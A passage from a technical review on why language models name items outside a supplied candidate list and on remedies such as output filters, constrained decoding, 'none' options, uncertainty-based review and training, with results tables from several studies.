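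A model's activations also reflect whether it knows anything about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into simpler patterns, to look for patterns that distinguished the two groups.

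A "known" pattern was active for names like Michael Jordan, and an "unknown" pattern was active for names like "Michael Joordan". Both worked across all four subjects. The patterns came from the base model, before it was trained to chat, but steering the chat version with them also changed its behaviour. With the "unknown" pattern added, the smaller Gemma model declined almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. With the "known" pattern added, it declined slightly less often than without steering, and it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

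Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism for the effect. Some attention heads extract facts about a name and pass them to the end of the prompt. These heads gave more weight to known names, and adding the "unknown" pattern reduced that weight even when the name was famous. The evidence is causal, but the added patterns were about twice the size of the activations, making the intervention far stronger than what normally occurs in a model. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

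Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A circuit that leads the model to decline to answer is active by default, and internal patterns for known names suppress it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that hallucinations can occur when these patterns suppress the circuit by mistake, for example when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not.

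These results complicate the claim that models invent mostly when they are uncertain. The model invented facts about Wilson Brown when the researchers made the name look more familiar. But Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate internal pattern, common in text about undisclosed or unknown facts, that distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73%. So wrong answers tended to come with an internal sign of uncertainty, but there were many exceptions.

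#### A signal that does not change the answer

The most recent of these studies, *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026), shows that a model can carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer as if the name were familiar. The researchers used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and replaced the real names in sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in" with invented names of a similar background. In samples they checked, the invented names hardly ever occurred in the training text.

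In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC above 90%. It worked best just before the middle layers. Yet the models usually named a specific place for the invented people too. When the researchers compared the probabilities of prewritten endings, larger models gave a wrong specific place a higher probability than a safe phrase such as "his hometown", while the smallest models did the reverse.

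Another language model made up the invented names, which may differ in style from real ones, so the probe may have picked up something other than familiarity. The Pythia models also had no training in declining questions, so it isn't surprising that they answered. But the result shows that improving a model's internal signal of familiarity would not be enough, because something also has to connect that signal to the answer.

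#### What familiarity could do to a list

Familiarity signals could favour a well-known absent gene over an obscure listed one. No study has tested this with a list, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the right answer is PASD1, which is on the list, and KDM6A is not:

1. PASD1 is little known, so the heads that extract facts give it less weight, and little about its role in disease reaches the end of the prompt.
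2. The other listed genes fit no better, so no candidate stands out.
3. The symptoms themselves call up KDM6A through associations learned in training.
4. Familiar features of the case suppress the circuit for declining, and the model answers "KDM6A".

The first two steps would level the listed candidates, which in the earlier mixture example let an absent gene rank first.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The familiarity signals were measured on names in the prompt, and KDM6A isn't in the prompt, so they can't make the model more likely to name it until the model has already recalled it. Unfamiliar names on the list should also make the model more likely to decline, so it would give fewer names from outside the list. Researchers could settle this by adding the "known" pattern to the obscure genes on a list and checking whether outside names become rarer.

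### Inside models that invent tools

Only the tool experiments here combine internal measurements with calls to unavailable items. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning training made a small Qwen model invent and misuse tools far more often, then looked for the cause in its activations.

The researchers first compared the model's activations before and after training on school mathematics, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests that needed a missing tool. They concluded that the training had disrupted the parts of the calculation that deal with tools.

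An appendix to the same paper weakens this conclusion. The researchers examined the model trained on tool tasks, whose hallucination rate rose to 90.2%. Similarity fell to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers, about equally for tool tasks and mathematics problems. The change was therefore not specific to tool tasks, although the tasks tested did supply the tools they needed.

The comparison also lacks a control. Mathematics training might change the activations for any unfamiliar kind of prompt, such as a history question, as much as it did for tools. A change in activations isn't necessarily harmful.

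Yin and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct responses from hallucinated ones. From layer 20 onwards, probes on the running total of activations were right more than 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Probes on the separate outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks averaged 52% and 54%. The researchers suggest that hallucination results from many small differences adding up rather than from a failure in one place.

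This is possible, but the probes may be detecting the hallucination and not its cause. The researchers say they compared responses to identical queries. If the whole prompt was identical, the activations up to its end would be identical too, and any difference would have to come from text the model had already begun to write, such as "I used the tool." Detecting that text in the activations would not explain why the model wrote it.

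The probes also use the behavioural tests' broad definition of hallucination, so they don't isolate calls to invented tools. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete causal explanation. They did not patch or steer the model to see whether the invented calls would stop.

### The missing trace

The mechanism that leads models to name unlisted items is still a hypothesis based on evidence from other tasks. The evidence on copying comes from tests that used real lists but ranked only the listed items. The evidence of conflict between prompt and memory comes from tasks where models answered questions using documents, and the evidence on familiarity signals comes from open questions and unfinished sentences.

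A complete trace would start with two nearly identical prompts, one that leads the model to write KMT2D, which is on the list, and another that leads it to write KDM6A, which is not. Researchers would copy parts of the model's computation on the first prompt into its run on the second until the answer changed. If restoring the filter heads were enough, that would mean the model had failed to use the list. If the researchers also had to weaken the late feed-forward networks, that would mean memory had overridden the model's correct choice. They would then have to repeat the experiment with clear and with vague symptoms, because the mechanism might differ between the two.

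## Trials of remedies: filters, constrained output and training

Developers can deal with names that are not on the list by checking the finished answer, by controlling what the model can write, or by training it differently. Any of these methods can make such names rare, and some make them impossible. The user may instead get a blank, the wrong item from the list or the right answer.

### Checking the finished answer

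The simplest remedy is a program that compares each name in the answer with the list. Wei (2025), in *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery*, built one into a search tool for staff of Head Start, a US programme for young children. Staff describe what they need, and the tool looks for the right module among more than 150 in their software:

1. A conventional search program picks 15 modules and numbers them.
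2. GPT-4o ranks the modules that fit, giving the number and exact name of each.
3. A program checks that each number is on the list and that the name belongs to that number.
4. The program deletes any entry that fails.

Asking a model for both an item's number and its name catches some mistakes. If ZNF560 is the fourth gene on a list and KMT2D is the fifth, a model that writes "4, KMT2D" has made a mistake. A program that read only the number would accept ZNF560 without detecting it.

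The tool put a suitable module first for 81% of the test queries, compared with 38% for a language model that received the whole catalogue and had no check. The check may have contributed little to this difference. Without any language model, the search program already put a suitable module in its top five for 90% of queries, and adding GPT-4o raised that figure to 94%. Wei doesn't report how many entries the check deleted, and the test used only about a fifth of roughly 80 queries.

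A filter removes names that are not on the list but does not replace them with the correct ones. Accuracy rises among the remaining answers, as it does when researchers drop invalid labels, but the system answers no more questions correctly than it did before.

Asking the model again can fill some of the blanks. At temperature 0, the second request has to be worded differently, for example by stating which name failed. At higher temperatures, the model may still repeat the same invalid name, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with nonexistent agent skills. A second answer that passes the check can still be wrong.

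Some systems instead replace a name that is not on the list, as eBay's software does with common unlisted topics. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes BIGRec, which recommends the catalogue item closest in meaning to the model's text. This leaves no recommendation empty, but when the model names a film that the catalogue lacks, the system recommends a different film.

### Leaving the text unchanged

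A closed list is safer when the system is allowed to do nothing. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) used one to correct names in speech transcripts, where software might write "cytiba" for the company Cytiva. A language model proposes corrections after receiving several versions of the transcript and up to 200 similar phrases from a list of known names. A program rejects any correction that is not on the list or is spelt too differently from the original. A language model then reviews the rest. If no correction survives, the text stays as it was.

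Kumar and Sachdeva tested this on recordings of companies' earnings calls, with a list of 1,013 names. They then removed part of the list to see what would happen if it were incomplete. These results are for GPT-4o-mini:

| Share of the list kept | Error rate on words in names | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.88% | – |
| 25% | 14.60% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 13.34% | 16.0% |
| 75% | 12.23% | 23.0% |
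| 100% | 11.40% | 28.2% |

Even a quarter of the list was better than no correction. Kumar and Sachdeva conclude that when a name is missing from the list, the system loses a chance to correct it but doesn't introduce a new error. This is mostly right, but the system can still insert a listed name where it doesn't belong. If a list contained "Jan Hansen" but not "Jon Hansen", the two spellings would be similar enough to pass the system's check, and it could replace the correct name with the wrong one. With the full list, the system found 85.3% of the names spoken, up from 79.0%, but the share of names in the transcript that were correct fell from 92.7% to 90.3%.

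A single prompt with the same candidate names and no checks had an error rate of 10.60% on names, lower than RECOVER's. However, it changed 5.85% of the transcript's tokens, compared with 0.21% for RECOVER, and dropped far more words that weren't names. RECOVER cost about three times as much to run.

The method works because it can fall back on a transcript. A gene-ranking system could do something similar only if another program had ranked the genes first. It would then keep that ranking whenever the language model's answer failed a check.

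### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents the model from outputting names that are not on the list. The software stores the permitted names in a prefix tree, where names that start with the same tokens share a branch until they differ. At each step, it uses the tree to find which tokens can come next, blocks all others, and rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens to add up to 1.

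Much of the research on this problem comes from entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to an entry in a database such as Wikipedia. GENRE, an influential system introduced by Nicola De Cao and colleagues in 2020, writes the title of a Wikipedia article token by token, and a prefix tree of titles keeps it from writing one that doesn't exist. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later entity linker that sometimes invented titles without such a tree, so its developers added a dictionary of real ones.

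*AGNUS LLM* (Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues, 2025) applies a prefix tree to short lists of candidates. For a sentence about Mika and Grand Prix racing, the candidates include a racing driver and a singer of that name. After "Mika", the software allows only tokens that lead to one of the candidates.

The researchers compared this with letting Llama 3 write freely and then taking the candidate most similar to its reply. The scores are F1 on a standard set of texts called AIDA:

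| How the prompt identified each candidate | Free writing, then closest match | Blocking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web identifier | 0.765 | 0.840 |
| Name | 0.698 | 0.745 |
| Description | 0.677 | 0.702 |
| Type, such as "person" | 0.331 | 0.392 |

Blocking raised the average from 0.618 to 0.670. When the researchers let the models write freely and accepted only exact matches, the scores were close to zero, so the models seldom reproduced a candidate exactly. The best version with blocking scored 0.840. The remaining errors include wrong picks and cases where the right entry was not among the candidates. GENRE also makes many wrong picks. It scored 0.933 on AIDA, for which it had been trained, but 0.542 on KORE 50, a small set of sentences with very ambiguous names.

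#### How blocking can change the winner

Suppose the list contains Anna Berg and Carl Dahl, but the model's most likely answer is Anders Holm, who is not on it. The first token is "An" with a probability of 0.70, "Carl" with 0.20, and something else with 0.10. After "An", the token "na" has a probability of 0.03, and "ders" has nearly all the rest. The remaining tokens in each name are certain.

The model would write Anna Berg with a probability of 0.70 × 0.03, or 0.021, and Carl Dahl with a probability of 0.20. Together the listed names have 0.221. The two ways of keeping to the list then give opposite results:

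| Method | Anna Berg | Carl Dahl |
|---|---|---|
| Compare whole names | 0.021 ÷ 0.221 = 9.5% | 0.20 ÷ 0.221 = 90.5% |
| Block tokens step by step | 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 77.8% | 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 22.2% |

At the first step, "An" and "Carl" can each begin a permitted name, so the software blocks only the other tokens, which have a total probability of 0.10. If it then writes "An", it must block "ders", which leaves only "na". Nearly all of Anna Berg's probability comes from Anders Holm, because the two names start with the same token. At temperature 0, the software would choose Anna Berg every time.

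The output is always valid, but the method has changed which name the model picks. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that blocking tokens does not usually give the same probabilities as taking the model's own distribution and keeping only the permitted answers. To get the second set of probabilities, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to complete a permitted name. In the example, that gives 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.021 for "An" and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 for "Carl". *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this bias and slow searches of the tree as the method's two main problems.

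Whether blocking helps depends on why the model was about to leave the list. If it had selected KMT2D and was about to write KMT2A by mistake, blocking the final A would produce the right answer. If it was recalling KDM6A from training, the software would accept the K and then force it to finish with some listed gene that starts with K, probably the wrong one. The user sees a valid gene symbol either way, but the software could record how much probability it blocked. In the example with Anna Berg, that was 97% at the second token.

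Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partly written names and comparing them later. If the software kept two names and compared them by the model's original probabilities, it would choose Carl Dahl. But with a long list, the search may drop the best name before reaching the later tokens that favour it. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) combines beam search with a prefix tree to recommend items.

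#### Scoring every name whole

Another way to avoid the bias is to calculate the full probability of every permitted name and pick the most probable. Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this with class labels in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* because their models could write labels outside the permitted set. They chose single-token labels, so two labels could not share a first token as Anna and Anders do.

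Scoring each listed label as a whole prevents a model from naming an unlisted one, but the model can still pick the wrong label. On a task with only three labels, GPT-2, a small model, had an F1 of 0.776 after training on all the examples and 0.389 after training on a tenth of them.

Names of different lengths are harder to compare, because each extra token tends to lower the probability of the whole name. Developers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, but that can favour long names too much. Carl Dahl, at two tokens, has an average probability per token of √0.20, or 0.45. If Anna had a double surname that brought her name to eight tokens, her average would be the eighth root of 0.021, or 0.62. Her name would score higher than Carl's because its later tokens are certain, even though the whole name is only about a tenth as likely.

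In a separate test, Noullet and colleagues scored candidates based on this kind of average. Mistral 7B scored 0.382 on AIDA when the software chose the candidate with the best average, compared with 0.867 for its best version with blocking. The two tests may have presented the candidates differently. Still, comparing whole names is not necessarily more accurate in practice, even though it avoids the bias in the example.

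Scoring takes more computation as the list grows. Twenty genes of four tokens each require 80 token probabilities, but a catalogue of a million toys would require several million for every customer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation*, explain that shops therefore use simple programs to cut the catalogue to a few hundred items before applying a better model. A model that writes an item's identifier doesn't have to score each item. With 1,000 possible tokens at each of ten positions, it can distinguish 10³⁰ items while comparing only 1,000 options at a time.

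A system can also ask about each candidate separately and rank the candidates by the probability of "yes". Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger tested this in *LELA* (2026) on names from fan sites about subjects such as Lego and Star Trek. The method took 1.3 seconds per name but was right only 27.2% of the time when the correct entry was available. Having a reasoning model choose among the ten highest-scoring candidates raised accuracy to 83.1% but took 44.4 seconds. A faster reasoning model reached 78.3% in 7.1 seconds.

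### Structured-output tools and their effect on accuracy

Developers no longer have to build constrained decoding themselves. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes the structured-output modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developer supplies a schema for the form of the answer, and the provider's software blocks tokens that would break it. Each provider supports only some kinds of schema. On financial filings with a schema of 369 fields, none of the output was valid.

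Long lists used to slow down tools that restrict a model's output to listed names. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, built a faster prefix tree at Amazon for lists of up to 10,000 names. In their test of many simultaneous requests, every answer was on the list, and the tree handled 219 requests a second, compared with 7.5 for XGrammar, a widely used general-purpose tool.

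The film and product recommender in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* cannot write a title outside its catalogue, but it can still repeat a title or end the ranking early. Removing each title from the tree of allowed titles once the model has written it would prevent the repeats.

Findings differ on whether enforcing a format makes answers less accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON, a common data format, from the effect of blocking any other output. Asking for JSON changed accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

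*Constrained Decoding* (2026) concludes the opposite, that the loss comes from telling the model to reason in a fixed format, and that enforcement can even help. Other results are mixed. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered that of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), it changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points for three models.

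The effect therefore has to be measured for each model and task. Enforcing a format from the first token is a likely cause of large losses, because it leaves the model no room to write down intermediate steps. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes this argument about small models, which may need those steps. *Constrained Decoding* describes a workaround that lets the model reason freely and constrains only the final answer. The workaround added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

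That approach suits a closed candidate list, where only the name needs a constraint. It also fits Kim and Jung's finding that a model made far more wrong picks when they told it not to explain its answer. But it does not solve the problem of a remembered name, because if the reasoning ends in KDM6A, the constraint will still force the model to write another gene.

Output in a valid format can also contain many wrong values. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* produced usable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the format did not always improve it either. With enforcement, GPT-5.4's share of usable replies fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

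### Adding "none" to the list

Constrained decoding forces a wrong pick when the right answer is missing from the list, unless the list includes a way to decline. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested such an option on 1,824 phrases that describe skills. For each phrase, the models could choose a match from a short list of candidates from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations, or answer "None of the candidates". ESCO had no counterpart for 813 of the phrases.

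| Model and search method | Chose "none" when nothing matched | Right skill when one existed |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small, search by meaning | 5.4% | 43.9% |
| Magistral Small, search by words | 7.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, search by meaning | 28.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, search by words | 39.1% | 39.6% |

Even the best of these combinations wrongly picked an entry for about 495 of the 813 phrases that had no match. Its overall accuracy was 39.4%, while a program that always answered "none" would have scored 44.6%. BLINK, an older entity linker trained on the ESCO classification, recognised only 1.4% of the phrases with no match.

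The worse search method led to more correct abstentions. Searching by words found the right skill for 80.8% of the phrases that had one, compared with 95.6% for searching by meaning. The candidates found by words may have been less similar to the phrase and so easier to reject.

Adding "None" to a prefix tree doesn't remove the bias that blocking causes. In the earlier example, suppose the remaining 0.10 probability at the first step all belongs to "None". At temperature 0, the software still starts with "An" and writes Anna Berg. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers instead gives Carl Dahl 62%, "None" 31% and Anna Berg 7%.

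Some systems give the model a separate chance to reject the whole list before it compares the options. The system in *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) first asks a language model whether any candidate matches a name in a historical text, and requires a yes or no answer. A second prompt asks for the most likely candidate.

Other systems decline to choose an entry when the candidates' scores don't meet a cutoff. In *DELICATE* (2025), the best cutoff differed between two collections of texts, and on one of them the F1 for recognising names with no entry was only 0.176. Giving the decision to a language model worked much better on texts with many such names. In *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025), a system that declined unless one candidate clearly stood out beat larger models on historical texts, although it also rejected some correct entries.

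### Sending uncertain answers to a person

Instead of declining to answer, a system can pass doubtful answers to a human reviewer. Ravikumar's audit showed that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers are doubtful. Repeating the question and checking whether the answer changes is a better way to identify them.

Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, had five fairly small models match 2,000 table entries to Wikidata, a public database. Most entries came with at least 45 candidates. The researchers ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and measured the spread of the answers by their entropy:

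H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of runs that gave answer y. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. If seven runs return Anna Berg and three return Carl Dahl, the entropy is 0.61, or 0.88 after dividing by the maximum for two answers. Cases with higher entropy are better candidates for review.

Reviewing the most uncertain cases first found many more errors than reviewing cases at random. To avoid running every prompt ten times, Bono and colleagues also trained a small program to estimate the entropy from the token probabilities of a single run. It was somewhat less accurate than ten runs for most models, but 10 to 20% of the data was enough to train it.

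No cutoff can catch a wrong answer that never changes. The table shows how often this happened with three of the models:

| Model | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs, answers varied | Same wrong answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 17% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 9% | 10% |
| TableLlama | 79% | 1% | 3% |

The remaining entries were right in some runs and wrong in others. TableLlama was the most accurate model, but it gave the same wrong answer every time on about three quarters of the entries it never got right. These errors were wrong picks from the list, not outside names, but they still show why a system that looks only for uncertainty will miss some errors, and why those can make up a large share of a better model's errors.

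### Training on lists

An early experiment trained models to keep to a list. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, gave models a list of random people and asked, for example, for the first five whose names began with E. A program could easily check whether each name in the answer was on the list. Before training, fewer than 17% of the answers from Orca and Vicuna, two 13-billion-parameter models, contained only listed names.

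The researchers trained the models either by changing their weights or by keeping the weights fixed and learning a vector to add to the system prompt. In some versions, they also trained the model to keep its original answers to ordinary questions. All versions got better at the names task.

Jones and colleagues wanted to reduce invention in other tasks, so they tested the models on answering questions from search results, summarising meetings and writing up medical consultations. They used GPT-4 to check whether each answer contained anything the source did not support.

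| What the researchers trained | Orca, unsupported answers | Vicuna, unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| Weights, on names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Weights, on names and ordinary questions | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| Instructions, on names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| Instructions, on names and ordinary questions | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Learning to keep to a list did not reliably carry over to other tasks, and changing a model's weights could make it invent items more often. One reason may be that the models learned irrelevant habits. Correct answers in the names task never contained a line break, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks and then stop before finishing an ordinary answer.

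In the medical reports, the best version of Orca mentioned 19.2% fewer terms that did not appear in the consultation, but only 1.4% fewer that did, so it was not simply leaving out details. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the tasks did not require a choice from a list.

Later recommendation systems often learn a particular catalogue during training. In *Unleashing the Native Recommendation Potential* (2026), more than 99% of the item identifiers that the trained model wrote were in the catalogue. *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders* (2025) likewise reports so few invalid items that it calls constrained decoding unnecessary in practice. But an item can be in the catalogue and still be a poor recommendation. The ten recommendations from that paper's system included the customer's next item only 3.4 to 5.5% of the time,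 depending on the type of product, though many of the others may have been reasonable suggestions. Learning one catalogue also would not help with a list that changes for every patient.

Training can also reduce wrong picks. Haffoudhi and colleagues had a larger model choose entries for names in Wikipedia articles, kept its correct answers, and trained smaller models on the reasoning behind them. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the fan-site names rose from 68.0% to 78.6%, about the same as the larger model's. Keeping only correct answers gives a model practice in choosing an entry, but not necessarily in declining when none fits. Training a model to decline has a drawback, since the preference training that made a small Qwen model invent fewer tools also made it worse at using real ones.

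### The remedies compared

None of these trials compared all the remedies on the same task, so the table describes their effects in general terms.

| Remedy | Outside names | Wrong picks | Abstention | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and delete | Removed, if the matcher works | Unchanged | Leaves a blank | Very low |
| Replace with the closest listed name | Removed | Often increased | None | Low |
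| Correct from the list or leave unchanged | No new ones | A few added | Keeps the original text | Several model calls |
| Block tokens | Impossible if enforced | Some added, though copying slips may be repaired | Only if "none" is on the list | Usually low, but some models lose accuracy |
| Score whole names | Impossible | Remain, and depend on how the score treats length | Only if "none" is on the list | Grows with the list |
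| Add a "none" option | Still possible without a constraint | Reduced, but often still common | Allowed, but models may seldom use it | Some right answers lost |
| Estimate uncertainty | Still possible without a constraint | Caught only if the answers vary | Passes the case to a person | Repeated runs or a trained estimator, plus the reviewer's time |
| Train the model | Rarer, but still possible | Depends on the training task | Can be taught, sometimes at the expense of right answers | Data and computing, with possible harm to other tasks |
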